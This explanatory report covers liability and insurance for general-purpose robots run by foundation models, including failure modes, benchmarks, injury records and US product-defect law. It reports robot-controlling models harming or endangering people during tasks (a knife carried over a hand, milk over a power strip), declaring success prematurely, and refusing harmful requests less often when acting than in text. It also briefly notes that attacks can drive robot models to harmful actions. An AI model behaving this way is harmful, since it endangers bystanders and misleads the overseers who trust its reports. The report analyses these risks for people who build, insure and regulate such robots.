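# Liability and insurance for general-purpose robots that run on foundation models

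## What are these robots, and who stands behind them?

A general-purpose robot is a machine meant to do many tasks in changing surroundings. It is directed by a foundation model, a large model that is trained on broad data and that developers can adapt to many tasks. Many of these robots are humanoid, with two arms, two legs and cameras in the head, though wheeled machines and pairs of arms on a bench can run on the same kind of model. When one of them injures somebody, liability law determines who owes the injured person money, and an insurer often pays it. With industrial robots, lawyers and insurers have mostly dealt with machines whose movements an engineer programmed in advance, but they can no longer safely assume that a robot works this way.

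### From the cage to the open floor

An engineer programs a conventional welding arm in a car factory with a sequence of positions, and the arm repeats it all day. If the car door fails to arrive, a simple arm will still go through the same motions. A fence keeps people out, and opening the gate cuts the power. After an accident, an investigator can read the program and find the movement that the engineer specified.

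Most robots are still roughly as Parada (2026) describes them in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, "pre-programmed or teleoperated for narrow, repetitive task sequences." A teleoperated robot is one that a person steers from a distance. Carolina Parada heads robotics at Google DeepMind, which sells an alternative to such robots, but the description is fair.

A person tells a robot run by a foundation model what to do in ordinary words, and the model computes the movements afresh from what the cameras show instead of following a stored list of positions for each job. In Parada's example, a person asks Apollo 2, a humanoid from the American company Apptronik, to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf. The robot walks to a table, picks up the can, takes a few steps to the shelves and puts the can in the bin, following a path that no engineer wrote.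 Customers want such machines because one robot can do many jobs without a new program for each. The lack of a written program also means that nobody can look up beforehand exactly what the robot will do.

### How the model produces a movement

The software that moves the robot's arms is usually a vision-language-action model (VLA), a foundation model that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. *HuGe* (2026), a research paper on humanoid control, explains that developers commonly start with a model that already relates pictures to text, then train it on demonstrations of robots doing tasks. The trained model is a very large set of learned numbers and contains no written rules for tasks such as lifting a crate.

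*CLIFT* (2026) gives an unusually concrete picture of the process. Its researchers worked with Gemini Robotics On-Device, a Google DeepMind VLA small enough to run on the robot's own computer, and used it to control a humanoid. The loop goes like this:

1. The robot supplies two images from its head, one regular and one wide-angle, along with measurements of its own posture: the positions of its upper-body joints, the angle of its torso and its height.
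2. From these and the instruction, the VLA computes a "chunk" of movement covering the next 1.6 seconds. For the arms and hands, the chunk contains target angles for each joint. For the legs it contains only a walking velocity and a heading.
3. A separate controller, which learned its job by trial and error, converts those targets into commands for every joint and keeps the robot upright.
4. Once the robot has carried out the chunk, the VLA takes in new images and computes the next one.

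The controller in step 3 follows whatever targets it receives, so a robot can stay perfectly balanced while its arms do the wrong thing. The timing matters too. In this set-up the VLA does not revise its plan until the chunk ends, and a hand moving at one metre per second covers 1.6 metres in that time. (Other set-ups may replan more often, and a robot can have separate sensors that stop it sooner.)

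A VLA on its own is best at short instructions. For longer jobs, a slower reasoning model may plan the steps. In July 2026, Google DeepMind released such a pair, the VLA Gemini Robotics 2 and a planner called Gemini Robotics ER 2 ("embodied reasoning"). Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describe how the planner breaks a request into steps and calls on the VLA to carry out each one. Meanwhile, the planner processes continuous video to estimate whether the step has worked, and then moves on or tries again. Those estimates are rough. When ER 2 sorts video frames into five bands of progress, it picks the right band 57.4% of the time. By Parada's account, the pair can keep working for several minutes and make hundreds of decisions.

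The planner can turn a sensible request into the wrong step, or the VLA can turn the right step into the wrong movement. An observer may not be able to tell which happened. The planner and the VLA may also come from different companies, because ER 2 can direct any VLA, not only Google's.

These products change quickly. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a more capable VLA on 10 November, little more than three months after its predecessor. Specialised robot models may also prove temporary. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* that the company broke up its separate robotics team in autumn 2026 after finding that its general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, could control robots directly. If that approach becomes standard, the same model that controls a robot will also write software and answer legal questions.

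### Who supplies what

Several parties are usually involved in building and using a robot that might hurt someone. The model developer trains the model. Developers that train the most capable general AI models, such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are called frontier developers. The robot maker builds the robot and sells it under its own name. An integrator may then install it at a particular site, connect it to the conveyors and stock software, and set its tasks. The deployer is the business or household that uses the robot. Each business may have its own insurer, with its own contract and view of what that contract covers.

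The deployer often does not own the robot. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026) identifies renting as a key way to deploy humanoids, especially in live shows and automated shops. The Chinese makers Unitree and AGIBOT are among the main companies behind these rentals. A lease adds another contract that the parties can use to shift the cost of an accident.

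How far a frontier developer is involved depends mostly on where the robot maker gets its model.

Some makers license the foundation model from a frontier developer. Google DeepMind is the clearest current supplier, and Parada names Apptronik, Boston Dynamics and Agile Robots as its partners. These relationships are still closer to joint research than to buying a standard part. In January, Boston Dynamics (2026), which is majority-owned by the carmaker Hyundai, announced that it would put Gemini Robotics models into its Atlas humanoid. It described research at both companies, aimed first at car factories, and published no licence terms. In July, DeepMind offered its VLAs only to early-access partners, but any developer could build on the ER 2 planner through Google's public programming interface. DeepMind can therefore choose who gets the model that moves the arms, but it has much less say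 over who uses the planner.

Other makers train their own models. The American company Figure worked with OpenAI from 2024 until February 2025, when it left to develop its own robot AI, as Shao recounts. AGIBOT, which ships more humanoids than anyone else, planned to launch the next version of its own model, GO-3, in autumn 2026, and its Chinese competitor Galbot has built VLAs for industrial work, according to Counterpoint Research (2026). In these cases the robot maker is also the model developer, so there is no separate developer to share the cost of a claim. OpenAI may also come to fill both roles, as it is developing a humanoid that its chief executive, Sam Altman, hopes to show publicly in 2027.

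A maker can also adapt a model with open weights, which are learned numbers that the developer has published for others to download. The chip company Nvidia presented GR00T N1 in 2025 as an open foundation model for humanoids, and papers on humanoid control such as *Language-Forcing* (2026) cite it. *HuGe* uses the GR00T design and another called π, both unaltered, and trains them on first-person recordings of people doing tasks and on data from the robot itself. A commercial maker can do much the same. The original developer may then never learn that the robot exists or what its owner uses it for.

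Real products can mix these arrangements. Hansen and Xu show Spot, the four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, fetching a snack while ER 2 sends commands and Spot's existing software handles the walking and grasping. If that robot knocked somebody over, it would have been following a plan from Google's model and moving under the control of Boston Dynamics' software.

### How many there are

Nobody counts general-purpose robots as such. The available figures cover humanoids, and they disagree badly.

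Counterpoint Research estimates that 16,000 new humanoid robots were installed worldwide in 2025, more than 80% of them in China, a figure many articles repeat. Other firms counted shipments that year. Omdia counted over 13,000, as cited in Fortune (2026), and IDC (2026) counted over 18,000.

A Chinese industry body, the China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100, reported that China alone shipped more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, or 97% of the world total (Tao and Zhang, 2026, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*). The report did not disclose its counting method (Liao, 2026, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*). Market research firms found far fewer. For the same six months, Counterpoint Research counted just over 22,000 worldwide, and IDC counted nearly 25,000 (TechNode, 2026, *China accounts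 for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1*). *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports a third firm's count of 19,100 and a second Chinese industry group's claim of over 30,000 from Chinese vendors alone.

China cannot have shipped 40,000 of the world's 25,000 robots, so the counters must be using different definitions or some of them are wrong. One possibility is that the industry bodies include small, cheap humanoids that the research firms leave out. The three firms' range of roughly 19,000 to 25,000 looks like the better guess, since they arrived at it separately and have less reason to flatter the industry. Counterpoint's latest update, which DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reported on 4 December, has over 16,000 shipped in the third quarter and over 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026. (This 16,000 has nothing to do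 with the one for 2025.)

Even China's share of the humanoid robot market is unclear. TechNode puts it at 77.9%, while *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) puts it at 95%, both using figures from IDC. Perhaps one figure covers robots delivered in China and the other robots from Chinese makers. Shipments can also differ from sales. Liao reports that Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215.

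For injuries, where the robots work matters more than the total number. According to Counterpoint, more than 60% of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, and about 19% went to service and guidance. Manufacturing took 13%, or roughly 2,900 robots, and warehousing and logistics took 5%, or roughly 1,100. Some of these humanoids probably do not run on a foundation model, since a dance routine does not need one. The totals also leave out every VLA-driven robot that isn't a humanoid.

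Frontier developers' share of this market looks small so far. Five Chinese makers (AGIBOT, Unitree, Galbot, UBTECH and Leju) accounted for 86% of shipments in Counterpoint's count, and none of them is among the partners DeepMind named. All other makers combined shipped about 3,000 humanoids in six months. This could change quickly, as Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 shipments in all of 2026, and between April and September IDC raised its 2030 forecast from 510,000 to more than 750,000.

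### The warehouse example

The warehouse example is an invented accident that involves each of the parties. A warehouse leases a humanoid robot to move crates in an aisle that people also use. The maker licenses the robot's foundation model from a frontier developer. One night the developer releases an update to the model, and the maker installs it on all its robots of that type. The next morning a supervisor gives an instruction that the robot has carried out correctly for weeks. This time the robot misinterprets it, swings round with a loaded crate and hits a person standing nearby. The model caused the wrong movement, while the motors, cameras and balance controller all worked as designed.

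The injured person might be a warehouse employee or an outsider, such as a visiting delivery driver, and the law often treats the two very differently. In both cases, a court might order a company to pay on one of two basic grounds. The first is negligence, which means that somebody failed to take reasonable care and harm resulted. For instance, the maker might have installed the update without testing it. The second is strict liability, which covers harm from a defective product without proof that anyone was careless. The injured person still has to show that the product was defective, which is harder when the robot learned the behaviour in training and nobody programmed it.

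Most businesses buy insurance against such claims. They pay a premium, a regular fee based largely on the losses the insurer expects, and the insurer pays covered claims up to the policy limit, the maximum sum stated in the contract. If the injury costs $3 million and the warehouse's policy has a limit of $1 million, a warehouse that is liable for the whole sum must find the other $2 million elsewhere. The frontier developer pays none of this unless the injured person sues it directly or a company or insurer further down the chain has the right to pass the cost up.

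## How do they fail, and whom have they hurt?

In the warehouse example, the robot misinterprets an instruction it has followed correctly for weeks. General-purpose robots fail in other ways too, and the cause can affect who pays. Different companies may be responsible for a supervisor's vague order, a planner's bad route and a failed balance controller.

### How things go wrong

The model can misjudge where things are, what the person wants or whether the job is done, because it has to infer all three from camera images and a sentence. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey by the group Grid Robotics, collects test results for frontier models that direct robots. In one test, the best of them recognised 42.79% of the questions that nobody could answer from the available images, compared with 91.17% for people. A robot with this weakness may pick one of two similar crates when it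 should ask which one the supervisor means. Models also tend to report success too early, so a robot might move on from a crate that isn't properly on the shelf.

Even a correct reading of the scene goes out of date while the robot decides what to do. The survey defines "observation age" as the time between capturing an image and the resulting movement taking effect. Frontier models take seconds to tens of seconds to make each decision, and somebody walking at 1.4 metres per second covers seven metres in five seconds. Tests often leave out this delay. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pauses its simulator while the model computes, because otherwise the model would fail many tests simply by reacting too slowly. On the hard routes of a benchmark called RT-Safe, collisions were 12.3 times as common when the simulated world kept moving as when it paused.

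Unfamiliar surroundings cause trouble because a VLA outputs some movement whatever the cameras show, even in scenes unlike anything in its training. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports that the 2025 VLA of the same name earned a progress score of 0.83 on familiar tasks and 0.81 when the scene looked different, but only 0.54 when the task needed new movements. Failures don't always occur where a person would expect. In *Robo-Harness K1* (2026), a Gemini model operating a wheeled robot arm in a simulated kitchen moved objects from cabinet to counter in five of ten attempts, but never from counter to cabinet. It sometimes turned a microwave off, but never on. A customer who had seen it only empty the cabinet and turn off the microwave would reasonably expect it to do the reverse.

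A robot can make every movement accurately and still produce a dangerous result. A conventional collision check does not flag a path that ends with a phone in a bowl of water. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose frontier models direct control of a robot arm. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into water, GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon kept moving a knife above a hand that had reached into the target basket.

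The researchers gave five models 13 deliberately risky tasks on a real robot arm, with one run per task and no added safeguards. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon had the fewest harmful runs, with two each, and xAI's Grok 4.7 had the most, with ten. These counts include near misses, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. Thirteen runs are too few to rank the models with much confidence, but harm also occurred in 9% to 61% of runs in a simulated version, which tested four models with 276 runs each.

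Many failures are errors of movement rather than understanding. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) attributed 56% of 972 failures of single robot arms to control, meaning the execution of the movement, and 21% to cognition. With a multi-fingered hand, control accounted for 81% of failures. Typical faults were inaccurate positioning, collisions and lost grips.

A robot on legs can also fall. A heavy crate, a shove or a slippery floor may be too much for its balance controller. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Chinese robot that slammed into a wall while training for a competition, fell on its back and gave off a shower of sparks. Cutting the power to a robot that has to balance can itself make it fall.

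Updating a model can unintentionally change some of its skills, because further training adjusts numbers that the model uses for many tasks at once. The robot maker's own software may also suit the old model better than the new one. In one benchmark in the survey, restricting models to a library of ready-made skills raised the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 11% to 63%, but cut that of the later GPT-6 Astra from 92% to 61%. If a maker had switched to the newer model and kept the restriction, its success rate would have fallen from 63% to 61%, even though the new model could reach 92% without the restriction.

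Robot makers cannot always decline a model update. Google set its previous ER planner to shut down on 31 August 2026, a month after the successor came out, according to *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), an analysis on an AI vendor's blog. Every current version was still a preview, so developers had no stable release to stay on. The survey recommends retesting a robot's safety after model updates, with the robot acting and not just answering questions.

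People can also attack robot models deliberately, and researchers have shown that some attacks lead to harmful actions.

### Why no test can list everything a robot may do

The possible inputs to a general-purpose robot include every arrangement of objects, people and light, combined with every phrasing of a request and every possible history of the job so far.

Testing every combination of a hundred objects, a hundred places to put them and a hundred positions for a bystander would take a million scenes, even with only one wording of the instruction and one kind of lighting. On RoboQuest, a simulated kitchen benchmark in the survey, an average run with GPT-6 Astra took 53.8 minutes and cost $11.29. At that rate, a million runs would occupy one simulator for about a century and cost $11 million. A tester could use many simulators at once, but the next model update would put the results in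 doubt.

So testers take samples, which find common failures but miss rare ones. As the microwave example shows, they can't safely assume that similar tasks will go similarly. Automatic grading adds more errors. In one study cited by *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, a language model acting as judge failed on nearly 83% of unsafe robot runs, either passing them as safe or identifying the wrong step as dangerous. None of the benchmarks in the survey covers a role that lasts for days, although a warehouse would want to use the robot that way.

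### Measured reliability

Google DeepMind has published unusually detailed success rates for one version of its Gemini Robotics 2 vision-language-action model, which it tested on Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid with two kinds of hand and on a pair of Franka arms with grippers. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* and Utomo reproduce the company's figures.

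| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from a table | 68.4% |
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Tie a trash bag | 44% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Close a ziplock bag | 40% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
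| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Franka Duo, gripper | Insert parts precisely | 89.6% |
| Franka Duo, gripper | Assemble tool kits | 78.9% |
| Franka Duo, gripper | General pick and place | 74.2% |

The five results for the SharpaWave hands are all multiples of 4%, as they would be if each task was attempted 25 times. If DeepMind ran the tests that way, the true success rate behind the 92% result could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 99%. Gemini Robotics 2.5 has since replaced this model, so the table doesn't show the best that robots can do in December 2026.

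Adding a planner gives a robot more ways to fail. Utomo reports that in DeepMind's results, the ER 2 planner scored 60.0% when it directed a vision-language-action model (VLA) and 74.0% when it directed a person operating the robot remotely. The person presumably made up for some of the planner's vague or mistaken instructions.

VLAs can also fail when they are moved to a new type of robot. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the model card for the smaller VLA, reports final success rates of 53.3% and 75.6% on two robots that were introduced only in the last stage of training. DeepMind evaluated the model mainly on standing, two-armed robots and excluded the risks of moving around or controlling a whole body. A maker that installs it in a walking humanoid would have to test for those risks itself.

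Results for frontier models not trained specifically for robots vary even more. According to the survey, GPT-6 Astra scored 92.1% on a set of memory tasks, but 23.2% on RoboQuest and 19.0% on RobotWorld, which covers many kinds of robot. On RoboDojo alone, published results for Astra range from 22.48% to 85.0%, depending on the tools, guidance and number of steps that the testers allowed. The previous model scored 0.88% under the same conditions in which Astra scored 22.48%, so capability is rising fast. But many of the headline results come from single runs, and the survey concludes that they do not support claims of reliability.

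### The ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark

DeepMind also tests whether its planner has good judgement about danger. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, presented an earlier benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, which tests physical common sense: a box may be too heavy to lift, for instance, and nobody should hand hot coffee to a child. ASIMOV-Agentic, which DeepMind released with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026, tests the planner as the supervisor of a VLA. Parada and Hansen and Xu describe what the planner has to do:

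- refuse to call on the VLA for an unsafe action, and enforce safety constraints
- monitor the surroundings
- judge whether the robot can physically do the task, which includes limits on its reach and on the weight it can carry
- ask a person for help or clarification when it is uncertain

The launch posts give no score for ASIMOV-Agentic, as Utomo points out, because DeepMind put the results in a separate technical report. The posts do give scores for two other safety tests. ER 2 scored 97.9% on following safety instructions, and its predecessor scored 47.2%. On human proximity, with the distance set at one metre, they scored 93.0% and 51.1%. That is a large improvement in a few months, but anyone who built on the earlier planner had a model that failed about half the time on both tests.

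A 93.0% score is still far from what a safety engineer would want from a device that protects people. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the company's work on models that detect people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The planner's model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), prohibits using the model for safety-critical work, including in settings where a malfunction could foreseeably injure somebody. That seems to cover a humanoid carrying crates down an aisle it shares with people.

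Good answers on a written test may also fail to carry over to a robot's actions. In one experiment in the survey, six frontier models refused 72% of harmful requests in text and 18% when controlling a real robot.

### What an insurer can learn from a success rate

An insurer needs to know how often a robot injures people and how badly, but success rates measure only how often it completes its task. When Apollo 2 failed to screw in a light bulb, the usual result was probably just a loose or dropped bulb. A robot can also complete its task dangerously, as when the cup of milk reached the right basket by a route that crossed the power strip. On RT-Safe's hard routes, collisions rose twelvefold while the task completion rate stayed essentially the same.

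Nobody has published a measurement of how often these robots' failures injure people, and the expected cost of injuries depends heavily on that fraction. As a rough example, suppose a humanoid moves 200,000 crates a year and gets 99.9% of them right, which is far better than anything in the table. It still fails 200 times a year. If one failure in 10,000 injures somebody, at the $3 million cost used in the warehouse example, the expected cost is $60,000 per robot per year. If one failure in a million does, the expected cost is $600. The fraction depends as much on the site (how many people walk past, how heavy the loads are and how fast the arms move) as on the model.

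Success rates are still of some use to an insurer, because when a robot fails, somebody often has to go up to it and fix the problem, and conventional robots have injured many people who were doing this.

### The injury record

Programmed industrial robots have the longest record of harming people. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) lists 41 deaths found in the official US census of fatal work injuries. Stationary robots accounted for 83% of them. In 78% of cases the robot struck the worker while moving under its own power, and many of these accidents happened during maintenance.

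Severe but mostly non-fatal injuries show a similar pattern. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) identified 77 robot accidents between 2015 and 2022 in reports that employers had filed with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. Stationary robots caused 54 of the accidents, which led to 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures. Mobile robots caused the other 23, which led to 27 injuries, mainly broken legs and feet. The mobile robot accidents are probably the better guide to how a humanoid in an aisle might injure people, although its arms could also hit somebody in the chest or head.

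The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* summarises one OSHA case from February 2019. An employee troubleshooting a laser entered the machine and closed its interlocked door. The robotic arm then ruptured the employee's intestines. An interlock normally stops a machine when somebody opens the door, but it gives little protection to someone inside with the door shut. General-purpose robots that work without a fence avoid this hazard, but they put people within reach of the arm all day.

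Most people who encounter delivery robots have no connection to the business that runs them. Starship Technologies, whose small six-wheeled robots carry food and groceries along pavements, was sued in Arizona in July 2026. Such cases may reach court more readily than factory accidents, because the law often prevents injured employees from suing their employer, while a pedestrian can sue the robot's operator.

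For humanoids, the public evidence is mostly videos. A clip that spread in May 2025 shows a Unitree H1, hanging from a stand, suddenly thrashing its arms and legs while two men get out of the way. Landymore's example ended with damage to the robot. Videos like these rarely show what software was running, so counting them as failures of a foundation model would be a mistake.

Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the American robot maker Figure, sued the company in a federal court in California in November 2025. He alleges that Figure dismissed him that September for raising safety concerns. According to his complaint, he had warned executives that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied the allegations and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. The suit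 concerns his dismissal, so even if he won on every claim, that would not establish how often Figure's robots injure people.

### Why there is no reliable injury rate

Robots that run on foundation models have no known injury rate, because there is no count of injuries and no measure of how much the robots were used.

US employers must report deaths, amputations and hospital admissions among their workers to OSHA, but they need not say whether a robot ran on a learned model. This rule doesn't cover injuries to visitors, customers or people at home. A federal order requires companies to report crashes of self-driving cars, but no equivalent order covers robots. A robot maker may know of accidents that nobody else has heard about, and it has little reason to publicise them.

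The industry has not agreed on how to measure robot use when calculating injury rates. Injuries per robot would be the easiest to calculate, but estimates of humanoid shipments for the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two, and a robot in a storeroom would count as much as one that works two shifts. Injuries per operating hour would be better, but an hour in an empty aisle carries much less risk than an hour among people. The most informative measure might be injuries per hour with a person within reach. A robot's cameras could record those hours, but makers do not publish such figures.

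Even if every injury were reported, too few hours of operation would make the injury rate hard to estimate. If a machine has run for N hours without a serious injury, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence only that the true rate is below 3/N per hour. A maker with 100 robots, each working 520 hours in the three months before a new model arrives, would log 52,000 hours. Three months is about the interval between DeepMind's last two VLAs. Even with no serious injuries in that time, the true rate could still be as high as one every 17,000 hours, which is 11 or 12 a year across the fleet if each robot works 2,000 hours a year.

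Pooling many makers' records would help. If each of the roughly 4,000 humanoids that went to factories and warehouses in the first half of 2026 worked 1,000 hours, together they would run for 4 million hours. But some may not use a foundation model at all, and they have different bodies, models and software versions, so a low average injury rate could easily hide one dangerous combination.

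## When is a robot's learned behaviour a defect under US law?

A person injured by a general-purpose robot has to show that the particular product was defective and that the defect hurt them. They can sue without knowing how often such robots injure people, a figure nobody has. The robot maker is the natural company to sue. A robot is plainly a product, but courts have not settled whether software alone is one, so chatbot cases such as Garcia v. Character Technologies are important to model developers.

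US product liability is mostly state law, and the states differ. According to Chambers' *Product Liability & Safety 2026* (2026), a legal guide, an injured person can generally sue anyone in the chain of sale, even a retailer who knew nothing of the defect. California courts extended strict liability to bystanders in 1969 and to companies that lease products out in 1970 (Ramakrishnan, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A delivery driver hit by a leased robot in California could therefore sue without having bought or rented anything. A warehouse employee injured by a robot can usually sue its maker, even where the law bars a suit against the employer.

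Many courts take their definitions of a defect from the Restatements of Torts, non-binding summaries of the law published by the American Law Institute (ALI), a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. The second Restatement, whose product rule dates from 1965, and the third, from 1998, define a defective design differently.

### Manufacturing, design and warning defects

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a cracked joint in one robot out of a thousand. The maker is strictly liable for it, however good its quality control. In the warehouse example this claim probably fails. The maker installed the same update on every robot of that type, so the one that hit somebody was running exactly the software that the maker meant it to run. (A file that corrupted during the download would be another matter.)

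*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) would extend the category of manufacturing defects to cover inadequate training data. This would greatly help injured people because they would not have to propose a better design. But a gap in the data affects every copy of the model, and courts generally limit that category to flaws in individual units.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, worries that the malfunction category could cover too much. The third Restatement treats a malfunction as a departure from what the maker intended. An airbag maker intends the bag to inflate under certain physical conditions, so if it does and the passenger still gets hurt, the airbag has not malfunctioned. But AI developers tend to set goals such as "do not crash", and every crash departs from that goal. Read literally, the rule would make a robot maker strictly liable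 for every collision its safety software was supposed to prevent. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" because it falls on the companies that add safety measures.

A design defect affects a whole product line, so this category fits a trained model better. Courts use two main tests for design defects, and some states combine them.

Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The test could help the driver in the warehouse, since nobody expects a robot to follow an instruction safely for weeks and then hit someone with a crate. But few jurors have any experience of humanoids, so they may have to guess what an ordinary buyer expects. The test also works badly for bystanders. Ramakrishnan cites a case against a fertiliser manufacturer, brought after somebody had turned its product into a weapon. The court dismissed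 the claim because the plaintiff could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. A court could likewise judge the robot by what the warehouse expected of it, rather than by what the injured driver expected.

The risk-utility test weighs the dangers of a design against its benefits. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, reports that most courts now use some version of it for design defects. The third Restatement also requires the injured person to identify a reasonable alternative design. Sharkey says that few courts have adopted this version, but some states do require proof of a feasible alternative. According to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), this means proving that the maker could have used the alternative and that it would have been safer, practical and affordable.

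California puts much of the burden of proof on the maker. Under its standard jury instruction, the injured person must prove that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how serious and how likely the harm was, and whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost and what its drawbacks were. When there is little evidence of how a model would have behaved after different training, the maker is at a disadvantage in California, while the injured person is at a disadvantage in states that require proof of an alternative design.

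A product can also be defective because the maker failed to warn of a foreseeable risk. The maker in the warehouse example could have warned the warehouse that the overnight update might change how the robot responds to familiar instructions, and advised testing them in an empty aisle first. Courts often presume that people would have followed a proper warning, which helps the plaintiff prove causation. The maker may answer that the warehouse was a sophisticated user that already knew the risk. A vague notice that "the robot may behave unexpectedly" should count for little, since it gives the warehouse no guidance on what to do differently.

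A plaintiff can bring a negligence claim alongside all of these. The jury then looks at the maker's conduct, such as a decision to install an update on every robot overnight.

### What counts as the design?

Engineers did not choose the numbers in the model that made the arm swing. In Ramakrishnan's phrase, training leaves a model's weights "discovered rather than designed". But people made many other choices about the robot:

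- which demonstrations went into the training data, and how many of them had people nearby
- which model the maker used, in which version, and what standing instructions it added
- how much testing an update received, and how many robots got it at once
- the highest speed, force and load that the robot allows, whatever the model outputs
- whether a separate sensor and circuit can stop the robot without involving the model

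An injured person can attack any of these, and some are much easier to attack than others.

Better training is the hardest alternative to prove. An expert would have to say which extra data the developer should have used, and show that the resulting model would not have swung the crate or become more dangerous elsewhere, as retrained models sometimes do. By the statistical rule in the previous section, showing with 95% confidence that a retrained model causes less than one serious injury per million hours would take three million hours without one, and nobody will run that experiment for a lawsuit.

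In the warehouse example, the model the robot was running the day before is an unusually good alternative. It already existed, cost nothing extra, and had handled the instruction correctly for weeks. The maker's best reply is that a court should compare whole designs, not pick the version that happens to avoid one accident. Robots running the new model might hit fewer people overall while failing in a few new situations. If the maker has test records to prove this, that reply could well win. The maker could also argue that it had no choice, since developers sometimes retire old versions within weeks.

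An injured person might claim that the maker should have tested the update better. Ramakrishnan argues that "alternative design" is a confusing label for this complaint, which is about procedure and belongs under negligence. Causation is also hard to prove. Suppose the new model misreads the instruction once in 5,000 attempts, and a careful maker would first have tried it on ten robots for a week, giving each robot the instruction 50 times a day. Those 3,500 attempts would have had about a 50% chance of revealing the failure. The injured person has to prove that the trial would more likely than not have prevented the accident, and 50% is right at that threshold. Courts sometimes relax this requirement when the defendant's carelessness raised the risk of just the kind of accident that happened, so the claim could still succeed.

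A speed cap avoids most of these problems. Halving the speed of a crate cuts its kinetic energy by three quarters, and an expert can measure the impact force on a test rig in an afternoon. It does not matter why the model computed the swing or whether it would do it again, because the cap would have applied to any movement.

A separate stop has the same advantage, and its costs and benefits are fairly easy to set out for a jury. In a hypothetical case, the stop adds $5,000 to the price of a robot, and one robot in 200 without it causes a $3 million injury during its working life. The expected loss is $15,000 per robot, so the stop pays for itself if it prevents more than a third of those injuries. No one can do a comparable calculation for a proposal to train the model better.

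A plaintiff's case is also stronger if competitors already use the safeguard. *Operational Agency* (2026) makes this argument about Cruise, a robotaxi company whose car tried to pull over after hitting a pedestrian. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles over the manoeuvre. Waymo and Mobileye had published plans under which their cars stop safely after a collision, which suggests that Cruise could have done the same. A maker is in an even weaker position if its robot already has a safeguard but ships with it switched off. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, describe how plaintiffs' lawyers tell jurors "They didn't have to design it this way" and support the claim with disabled safety features and internal emails.

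Makers can respond that a stop triggered whenever somebody is within reach would leave a robot in a shared aisle standing still for much of the day. They can also point out that simply cutting the power won't work for a humanoid, so the alternative has to be a controlled stop that keeps it upright. A cap slows the work, though less if it applies only near people. The dispute is therefore about ordinary engineering trade-offs, which courts have weighed for decades.

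However, physical safeguards only help with injuries caused by force. The robot arm that carried milk over a power strip could have moved slowly and gently and still made the same mistake. Someone hurt by that kind of mistake may have no alternative design to propose except a model with better judgement.

Some plaintiffs' lawyers are trying a different theory, that a robot is defective simply because nobody can explain its decisions. Frank Ramos, a defence lawyer writing for CLM, an association for people who handle insurance claims, takes the theory seriously and lists possible alternatives, including a model whose reasoning people can follow, a log of the factors behind each decision, and a human override when the system's confidence drops. He recommends that defendants reply that explainable models often perform worse. That reply is strong for robots, because no simple, readable program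 can currently do a VLA's job. A log would not have stopped the crate. The override is the only alternative on his list that might have, provided the model's confidence was low before the swing.

### Proving what happened

In one respect a model is easier to investigate than a forklift driver, because an expert can put it back in the same situation. If the robot saved its camera images, joint positions and instruction, the expert can feed them to the same version of the model and see what movement it produces. Many VLAs begin each calculation from random numbers, so a single replay may not reproduce the swing, but a thousand replays would show how often it happens. The expert can then run the previous version on the same inputs. If the new model swings the crate in 40 replays out of 1,000 and the old one never does, the difference is good evidence that the update caused the accident, even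 if nobody can explain what changed inside the model.

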